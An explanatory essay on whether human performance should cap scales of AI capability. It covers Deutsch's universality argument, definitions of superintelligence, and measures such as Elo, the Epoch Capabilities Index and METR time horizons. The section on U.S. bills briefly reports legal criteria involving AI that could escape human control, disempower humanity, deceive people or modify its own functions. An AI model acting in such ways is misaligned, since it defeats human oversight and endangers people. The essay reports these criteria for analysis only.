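In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) starts from the fact that a computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other computer. He holds that all thinking is computation and that human brains are universal in this sense. If so, people can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which he expects technology to equalize. He therefore rejects the worry that people would be to AGIs as insects are to people.

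One objection is that a machine might have special hardware for ideas that people can't grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks something like this is possible, since people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch answered the objection in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argued that any part of a brain affects the rest by sending signals and changing chemical levels. An artificial device could compute the same signals and changes, so a person who lacked that part could add the device.

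*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents a similar conjecture about understanding neural networks, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything such a network does if they had enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In a weaker form, they could understand most of it.

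If Deutsch is right, there is no higher kind of thinking for machines to reach. But they could still be faster and have more memory, which would affect their results on almost any test. A machine that thinks like a good scientist but a thousand times faster could do the thinking of a 40-year career in about two weeks.

Deutsch replies that people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that anyone can expand human brains so easily. Even if Deutsch is right, human baselines come from people as they are today, so an enhanced person who thought a thousand times faster would also exceed what the scale can measure.

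Universality also allows for large differences between people. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had the lowest level of literacy and struggled with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes, except for people with serious brain defects. In his view the others lack the right "software", meaning knowledge, culture and motivation, just as an English speaker may never be motivated enough to learn Mandarin. Patel found it simpler to suppose that they have less cognitive ability, and pointed out that identical twins raised apart have similar IQs.

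Neither man convinced the other, but the question of a ceiling doesn't depend on who was right. Two people can both be universal thinkers and get very different scores on the same test, so a machine that is also a universal thinker could score far above them both.

Other critics doubt that people are universal. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, one commenter notes that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. A limit on how much someone can keep in mind then also limits which theories they can grasp. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes a similar point by comparing classes of computer. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in every possible formula, because some formulas have more nested brackets than it can track. People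 can keep about seven items in short-term memory. Yampolskiy argues that a machine that could keep a trillion would in practice be in a different class, even if infinite time would remove the difference.

Deutsch argues in defense that people have always extended their memory with tools, and he likes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But a person can use a tool to get an answer without understanding the answer. Another commenter in the discussion could work through an enormous calculation with an endless notebook and still not know what the result meant.

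In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) shares Deutsch's assumption that a computer could in principle simulate everything in nature, including the human mind, but he doesn't reach Deutsch's conclusion. He has a category for machines that are "incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans".

Deutsch wouldn't treat a full score as evidence of a limit. He argues that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

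### Does human data set the limit?

A more practical argument is that today's models learn largely from what people have written, so they may only be able to absorb and recombine human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. The model would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, so it seems very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. People took centuries to develop these concepts by observing the world and testing their ideas. If current models can't do the same, their rapid progress on benchmarks may slow once they have mastered what people already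 know.

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but successive models can get worse if each is trained on unfiltered output from earlier ones.

Even if models could learn only what people already know, they could outperform any individual. A model can learn from millions of authors, including chemists, lawyers and poets, and no person has read them all. It could reach 100% on a test based on what one person can do and still have a lot to learn from other people.

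Some systems also learn without human examples. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program improved on them by looking further ahead, and the network then learned from the improved moves, so each round started with a better player. Genewein and colleagues think similar methods could give language models training data slightly beyond their current ability.

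But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could quickly test which moves worked. A new theory in biology may need experiments that take months, however fast the AI thinks.

AI systems have also solved problems that no person had solved, which simple copying can't explain. Genewein and colleagues still classify most AI achievements so far, including proofs of new theorems, as exploration within concepts people had provided. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested the harder test of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said that no system could do this.

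This is the strongest argument for a limit near human level, because it identifies something current systems may be unable to do. But it applies to forming new concepts, not to speed, memory or the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that even if each AI stayed near human level, large groups of them might far exceed it.

### Does "intelligence" just mean the human kind?

Another argument is about the meaning of "intelligence". People use the word mainly for what people do, and psychologists designed intelligence tests to compare people with each other. A machine that does something no person can do may have a quality other than intelligence, just as a crane can lift more than any athlete without being athletic. If so, a system that matches people at everything has all the intelligence there is.

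Human level is the maximum only because these definitions of AGI stop there. If a machine kept getting better at proving theorems and designing drugs past that level, we would need another word for what was improving.

A measure can also be based on an animal and still apply to things that surpass it. In a debate on Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker compared the general factor in IQ tests to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how cars move. Horsepower originally compared engines with horses, without implying that engines couldn't exceed one horsepower.

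Pinker thinks the concept of "general intelligence" in debates about AGI is meaningless. Majumdar (2026) makes the weaker claim, in *The Relativity of AGI*, that generality has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar then measures generality as average performance over that mix of tasks.

Changing the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on exactly 95%. If the tasks it fails become slightly more common, it no longer qualifies, although its abilities are the same. A full score therefore doesn't show that a system can do tasks outside the mix, let alone that nothing better is possible.

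### The dispute over the human yardstick

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, want to drop human generality as a goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they argue that people seem general only because they rarely notice what they can't do. Evolution made people good at tasks they needed for survival, such as walking and recognizing objects. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write.

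Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose measuring it by how fast a system learns new skills. They don't expect one system to be the best at everything. A system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist, because it has to split limited resources between them.

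LeCun had already argued in public that people aren't general. In December 2025, Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is close to Deutsch's argument. Much like his critics, Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

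People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, but this is weaker evidence that human intelligence is specialized than it sounds. For example, there are 2^1024 rules, or about 10^308, that turn ten yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them, but almost all of them are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody has any use for. Useful tasks that people do badly, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, are better evidence.

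There are two better arguments for using humans as the yardstick. One is that people are the only known example of general intelligence, a view that Goldfeder and colleagues attribute to Hendrycks and colleagues and to Morris and colleagues. Without that example, test designers would have little to guide their choice among endless possible tasks.

The other defense is that matching people matters for work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, favors. An AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Human performance is clearly the right comparison for this purpose, and a system's learning speed would be only indirect evidence.

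Both defenses are good reasons to compare AI with people, but not to stop the comparison at 100%. An employer who learns that an AI can do a job as well as a person will also want to know whether the AI takes a day or a second.

Learning speed doesn't have to stop at human level, since a system could learn 100 or 1,000 times faster than people. But Goldfeder and colleagues offer no test or scores, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

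A measure of learning speed also needs a target. Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy in an hour and never improves further, while another takes ten hours to reach 80% but eventually reaches 99%. The first is faster to a target of 80% but never reaches a target of 95%. Using human performance as the target would make the measure depend on humans again, though only to decide when to stop timing.

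Testers would also have to account for what a system already knows, since a system that learned a task during training needs no time to learn it again. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence adjusts for prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it the closest definition to their own, but unlike Chollet, they don't want to compare AI with people.

### An open-ended scale doesn't prove unlimited intelligence

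Intelligence could have a limit even if the scale used to measure it has no maximum, just as people stop growing taller no matter how long the tape measure is.

Suppose a system reaches the human baseline of 1 and then improves by 0.5 in the first year, 0.25 in the second, and half the previous year's gain each year after that. Its results are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and they never reach 2. Because the scale continues past 2, this slowdown would be evidence that the system itself was approaching a limit, unlike a slowdown caused by a cap on the scale.

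On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly says there is no evidence for five assumptions about superintelligence, including that intelligence can grow without limit. Genewein and colleagues also expect limits, because signals can't travel faster than light, computation takes energy, and some experiments can't be sped up. Under one formal definition of intelligence, there is even a theoretical maximum, since no agent can score higher than AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run exactly.

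These limits can be far above human level. Proving that a chess program plays perfectly would require searching more positions than any computer could, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess. But chess programs have been beating world champions since 1997.

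## Definitions of superintelligence that raise the human yardstick

The limits on machine intelligence may be far above human level, so a definition of superintelligence has to set a threshold somewhere between the two. Most definitions set it by comparison with people. They require a wide margin over human performance, or they replace the average adult with the best person or a large group of experts as the basis for comparison.

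### Good, Bostrom and Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition of superintelligence in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers every intellectual activity and compares the machine with even the cleverest person at each one.

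Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could set off an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good gave no number for how far the machine must surpass people, and the argument doesn't depend on one, because a machine only slightly better than the best engineers might be enough to start this process.

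The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is nearly the same. "Greatly" is as vague as Good's "far", but "virtually all" is easier to meet than his "all", because a system can fail at a few things and still qualify.

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence:

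- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group or individual.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

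Speed is the easiest to measure, because testers can time a person and a machine on the same task. Quality has no obvious unit, and a difference in quality can't always be converted into speed or numbers. For example, no number of chimpanzees, however fast, would write a thesis. If David Deutsch is right that people can already understand anything a machine could, machines may not be able to exceed people in quality, but they could still exceed them in speed and numbers.

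In a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to specify how far superintelligence must exceed human intelligence. He defined three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. AI+ is close to Level 5 of Morris and colleagues' scale, and AI++ goes beyond it.

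Those gaps are hard to compare on a single test. A mouse and a mathematician can both run a maze, but their times would reveal little about mathematical ability. A mouse and a snail would both score zero on a mathematics exam, so the mouse's score would not show how far it is below the mathematician. Chalmers recognized that intelligence may not be a single quantity, and showed that the argument could use a more specific capacity instead, such as the ability to design AI systems.

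### Outperforming a whole research field

A single AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so one person is an odd comparison. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare it with large groups of experts. Their standard is the best result that people recruited from the entire world population could achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a group of the ideal size. Adding people who only get in the way doesn't lower this standard.

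The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI that developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people. The estimate is very uncertain, and the trend may not last ten years.

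To make their definition of ASI more concrete, Genewein and colleagues describe the human side of the comparison:

- tens of thousands of people at expert level, all well coordinated
- a single problem, on which they work for ten years
- the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010

An ASI has to reliably outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. The ASI also has to work faster than the group, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. At ten times the speed, it would have about a year to beat what 20,000 experts do in ten years, which is 200,000 years of expert work.

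The speed condition suits some problems better than others. A fast machine could find in one year a proof that would take the experts ten. But a trial to show that a drug still works after five years takes at least five years no matter who designs it, so a system could do all the thinking perfectly and still miss the deadline. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and it makes more sense for thinking time than for total time.

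### Why the experts have to use 2010 technology

Because the human baseline rises as technology improves, people could in the extreme case match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues chose the human group's size, time and technology so that the group couldn't build one.

A fixed date also keeps a system's status from changing when the system does not. Suppose a system solves a problem in one year that would take the 2010 group ten years. A group of the same size with modern AI assistants might solve it in six months. Compared with the modern group, the system would no longer be superintelligent, although it is as capable as before. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" has a similar weakness, because which work is most valuable changes over time.

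The choice of year still matters. The experts of 2010 had search engines, supercomputers and genome sequencing. They would be much easier to beat if they had only 1910 technology.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish AGI from ASI without drawing a sharp line. They take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Intelligence is continuous on this scale, so they need only a large gap between AGI and ASI, not exact values for either. They accept that a system at expert level in a wide range of fields, which would fall between their two definitions, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence.

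### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people.

Making human help unnecessary is usually harder for an AI than outperforming people. Suppose an AI solves 80 problems out of 100 and a group of people solves 50, including 10 that the AI can't solve. The AI outperforms the people, but together they could solve 90, so the people are still useful.

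The reverse can't happen if the team works well. A team that is free to ignore either partner should do at least as well as the better of the two:

S(AI and people) ≥ the larger of S(AI) and S(people)

If adding people doesn't raise the AI's score, the AI must be at least as good as the people alone. Real teams can do worse than this implies, because people sometimes overrule a correct answer. A test would have to distinguish people who add nothing from people who lower the score.

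The test is practical because researchers can give the same problems to the system with and without human partners, and nobody has to work with 2010 technology. But the measure must leave room for a higher score. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter, so people count as obsolete by that measure only because they can't raise a perfect score.

Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition. People can use AI to increase their abilities, perhaps far into the superhuman range, which could set the bar much higher than the first definition does. The name is also misleading. Even if people could no longer improve an ASI's thinking, they would still be needed to get results from it that they find useful.

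The obsolescence test also can't rank the systems that pass it, because adding people provides no benefit whether a system barely passes or is far more capable.

### Distance above the best person

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and what will follow, uses a gap between people as its unit. The gap between an ASI and the best humans has to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If H is the best person's result and M is the median professional's, the threshold T is:

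T = H + 2(H − M)

AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a separate milestone, so the definition of ASI starts a measurable distance above the best people. A similar definition applies to AI research alone, replacing H and M with the best and the median researcher at a leading AI project.

The forecasters needed a definite distance because their model simulates how long AI takes to get from one milestone to the next. One of them gave a 60% chance that ASI would arrive less than three years after AI could do all of a leading project's coding. The forecasters warn that the model converts research ability into general ability very roughly.

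Chess, which has a known rating scale, shows how the definition works. Let M be 2,500, the rating a player needs for the grandmaster title, and let H be 2,882, Magnus Carlsen's record. The gap is 382 points, so a superintelligent chess player needs a rating of 2,882 + 2 × 382, or 3,646.

Chess skill can also be expressed as odds instead of ratings. A rating difference of D points corresponds to odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, and Carlsen's odds against the median professional are about 9 to 1. On this scale, the median professional has a strength of 1, Carlsen has 9, and the threshold is 9 + 2 × 8, or 25. A third option is the share of points a player would win against the median professional.

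| Scale | Median professional | Best person | Threshold for ASI | Equivalent chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess rating | 2,500 | 2,882 | 3,646 | 3,646 |
| Odds against the median professional | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 25 to 1 | About 3,060 |
| Share of points against the median professional | 50% | 90% | 170% | Impossible |

All three scales rank the players in the same order, but their thresholds are very different. A player rated 3,646 would win about 99% of the points against Carlsen at his peak, and one rated 3,060 would win about 74%. On the third scale, no player can be superintelligent, because that would require winning 170% of the points.

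Rating lists for chess programs put the strongest above 3,600. These programs play mostly against each other, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's. Still, they would easily qualify on the second scale, might qualify on the first, and couldn't qualify on the third.

The same thing happens with time. Suppose the median professional takes ten hours to do a task and the best takes four. Measured in hours, the threshold is four minus twice the six-hour gap, or minus eight hours. Measured in tasks per hour, it is 0.55, or one task every 1 hour and 49 minutes. If gaps are ratios, the best person is 2.5 times as fast as the median, so the ASI must be 2.5 squared, or 6.25, times as fast as the best person and finish in about 38 minutes.

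Changing the scale moves the threshold if it stretches some gaps more than others, so changing from inches to centimeters, which stretches every gap equally, doesn't move it. Percentiles don't work at all because they stop at 100. The median professional is at the 50th percentile and the best is at the 100th, so an ASI would have to reach the 200th.

The threshold also depends on who counts as a professional. If enough weaker players turned professional to lower the median chess rating from 2,500 to 2,400, the threshold for superintelligence at chess would rise from 3,646 to 3,846, even though the best players were no better.

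Despite these problems, the definition contains something the others lack, a number that can keep rising:

g = (x − H) / (H − M)

Here x is the system's result. A system as good as the best person has a g of 0, and the AI Futures Project requires a g of at least 2 for ASI. The formula also allows values of 20 or 200. Reporting g for each skill, along with the scale used, would also show how far a system has gone beyond the threshold.

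### What lawmakers call superintelligence

Legal definitions set the bar much lower. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright. They published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, before the full text was available (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and introduced the bill later that month. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's definition of superintelligence.

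| Text | Comparison with people | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks | Must also be able to work autonomously for long periods, and potentially to change itself in ways that could escape human control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
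| Sanders and Casar's bill, as Stan describes it | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

METR and Genewein et al. use "AGI" to mean a system that matches people across most tasks. Such a system would meet the human comparison in the first two texts, although Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also requires its other two conditions.

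According to press reports on the introduced bill, a system now has to exceed human cognition to count as superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) refers to human cognitive ability in general, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) refers to human cognition across domains.

Dropping "match" probably changes little, because a system that improves steadily soon goes from matching people to exceeding them. The choice of people matters far more, since "human" could mean anyone from the median adult to the best expert in each field.

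The second way to meet Sanders and Casar's definition is to be able to destroy or disempower humanity. This criterion compares the system with everyone at once, including armies and governments. A system could meet it with a few dangerous abilities, even if it were worse than people at most tasks. Nobody can safely test this in full, so regulators would have to infer whether a system qualifies from smaller tests.

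The two bills also use their definitions for different purposes. Hawley and Blumenthal's would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalization. The ban carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison, so a developer would need to know much more precisely where the threshold is.

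A low threshold makes more sense for a ban than for a scientific scale. A law that took effect only after a system had outperformed a whole research field might come too late to prevent anything. Sanders and Casar's bill would act even earlier, by also banning systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. According to Roll Call, these include the abilities to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify their own functions.

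Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that these traits make the ban too broad. One of them is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models could already automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the bill would ban existing systems even if nobody considers them superintelligent, and the comparison with human performance would hardly matter in practice.

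Both bills also set a threshold based on training computation, which doesn't depend on a comparison with people. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts a system as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and Sanders and Casar's sets the figure at 10^25. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, but it doesn't measure what the system can do. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that each year developers need only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same performance. At that rate, a model trained just under a fixed threshold could match one trained two years earlier with nine times as much computing power.

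### A higher threshold also fills up

Raising the yardstick separates systems that get the same score on the earlier measures. A system slightly better than the median adult at everything gets 100% under a capped human comparison, but it is far from an ASI by Genewein and colleagues' definition. That definition does not distinguish between two systems that both beat 20,000 experts. Both are ASIs, even if one needs a year for work the other finishes in an afternoon.

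The same happens with scores. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* rates AI agents on ten properties, including planning and memory, and converts each raw result r into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (r − L) / (U − L), cut off at 0 and 1

L is a strong current baseline, such as a well-tuned AI agent, and U is a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. Using an expert team instead of the average person as the target raises the cap on the score but does not remove it. If the baseline agent solves 20 problems and the expert team solves 60, an agent that solves 60 and one that solves 600 both score 1.

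Raising the yardstick also makes human performance much harder to measure. If each expert costs $150,000 a year, having 20,000 of them work on a single problem for ten years would cost $30 billion, and an ASI has to outperform the group on virtually all tasks. The experts would also have to forget everything people have discovered since 2010. Genewein and colleagues call the group hypothetical and don't propose to assemble it.

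Researchers could test small groups and extrapolate, but the answer would depend heavily on how much they assume each doubling of the group speeds up the work. Suppose 10 experts solve a problem in 100 days and 20 experts solve it in 60. Reaching 20,000 experts takes about ten more doublings. If each one cuts the time by 40%, as the first did, the large group needs less than nine hours. If each cuts it by only 20%, the group needs more than six days, about 18 times as long. Beyond some size, adding people might slow the work down.

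A cheaper substitute is to compare a system with past research. Some fields had tens of thousands of experts between 2010 and 2020, and their results are on record. Developers could train a system only on material from before 2010 and see whether it produced a field's main results from that decade within a year. Hassabis's test, which limits a system to what Einstein knew, is similar. A system that failed would probably not be an ASI by Genewein and colleagues' definition. One that passed might still do worse than the hypothetical group, because the real experts divided their time among thousands of problems instead of working together on one.

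## Scales built from AI results instead of human coverage

Researchers can rate AI systems by their results against each other, as chess players have been rated for decades, or by the difficulty of the tests they pass. Both kinds of rating can keep rising after the systems overtake people.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, uses only the results of games. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's expected score per game is:

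E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 50% of the points. A lead of 100 rating points raises that to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. After each game, player A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where K is a constant, S is A's actual score and E is A's expected score. If K is 10, beating an equal opponent adds 5 rating points, while beating one rated 400 points lower adds less than 1.

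The Elo formula contains no human baseline. Suppose one program scores 64% against the world champion, a second scores 64% against the first, and so on up to a tenth. Each is rated 100 points above the last, so the tenth is rated 1,000 points above the champion, who could expect to score about 0.3% against it.

The strongest chess programs are rated over 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's record rating, and they still differ in strength. AlphaZero scored about 57% of the points in its 1,000-game match against Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of 52 rating points.

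The draws make AlphaZero's lead look much smaller. If only the 161 games with a winner counted, it would be about 565 points. Draws also become more common as both sides play better. Most experts think that a perfectly played game of chess is a draw, so even a perfect player couldn't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. Against an opponent who makes such a mistake in 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest, the perfect player's lead would be only about 7 points. Chess ratings therefore probably do have a maximum, but it comes from the game rather than the rating formula. Organizers of computer tournaments often start games from unbalanced positions to get more decisive results, with each program playing both sides. The ratings then depend partly on which positions the organizers choose.

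Elo ratings measure only differences, and chess programs play mostly against each other, so adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about those games. Games between people and programs could put both on one scale, but they are now so one-sided that the gap is hard to estimate. If a grandmaster draws one of 100 games against a program and loses the rest, the estimated gap is about 920 points. With two draws it is about 800, and with none it is infinite.

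Elo ratings also work for tasks other than games, as in the Remote Labor Index and Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. But someone has to judge which result is better, and that is harder when no person could have done the work. The ratings also assume the systems have a consistent order. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can predict all three results.

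### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Chess players can always find new opponents, but most AI benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period. Their method uses the same kind of curve as Elo, with a benchmark as the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

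C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer takes a table of benchmark scores, usually with many gaps, and finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and a is 1 for both.

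| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | Not tested | 2 |
| Y | 98% | 50% | 4 |
| Z | Not tested | 88% | 6 |

Models X and Z have no benchmark in common, but model Y was tested on one of X's benchmarks and one of Z's, and its two scores show how much harder Z's benchmark is. The method can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if the old model's benchmarks are no longer in use.

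The research group Epoch AI publishes scores from this method as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index sets the size of a point by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with IQ, differences between scores are meaningful, but ratios are not. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years before its analysis as in the previous two years. The growth sped up in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

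The index does not mark human level. If people took the same benchmarks, the formula could score their capability too, and a model's lead over them would be measured in points, with no built-in maximum.

The index needs a steady supply of harder tests. In the example, Z is as far above Y as Y is above X. On the easy benchmark, Y's expected score is 10 percentage points higher than X's, but Z's is less than 2 points higher than Y's. A few faulty questions could hide a difference that small. On MMLU, for instance, a popular multiple-choice test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

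*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes a version of the index that Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview and that adds internal benchmarks to public ones. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model's results, the ECI doesn't saturate the way many individual benchmarks do, but this is true only while someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. If two models scored 100% on every benchmark, the best-fitting capability for both would be infinite, and the index couldn't distinguish them.

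A new benchmark can also be too hard. If every existing model scores zero on it, its difficulty could be anything above a certain level, so it can't yet extend the scale. The best additions are tests that some current models pass and others fail.

A single score can also hide the fact that a system is far above human level in some areas and below it in others. For such a system, the score depends on which tests exist. If most new benchmarks test programming and mathematics, a model that improves only at those will rise on the index, even if it still can't remember a conversation from two days ago.

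### METR's time horizon

METR expresses ability as an amount of human working time. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it in four steps:

1. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in areas such as programming, cybersecurity and machine learning.
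2. They had AI agents attempt the same tasks.
3. They fitted a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. They found the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's estimates of the time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which are about 55 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%. These two estimates make b about 1.4, so the model should complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks.

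*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simpler explanation for the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute that a human would need for the task, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. This predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to METR's figure of 20 minutes.

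Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at around 110 minutes. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would grow from 110 minutes to a month of full-time work in less than four years.

Hours are easier to understand than index points, but equal multiples of time are not equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.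 A rapid rise from 3 to 30 minutes would make AI seem to be improving faster than it was.

Longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be simple, such as web searches, while the long ones demand expertise in fields like machine learning. A longer horizon may therefore partly reflect more knowledge. Some tasks also take people a long time only because people are slow at them, so an AI that checks a million entries in a table hasn't necessarily learned to manage a long project.

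### The shortage of long tasks

Researchers can estimate a time horizon reliably only if some of their tasks are too long for the system. If it completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond any they tested, and a small change in the curve's shape can move the estimate a lot.

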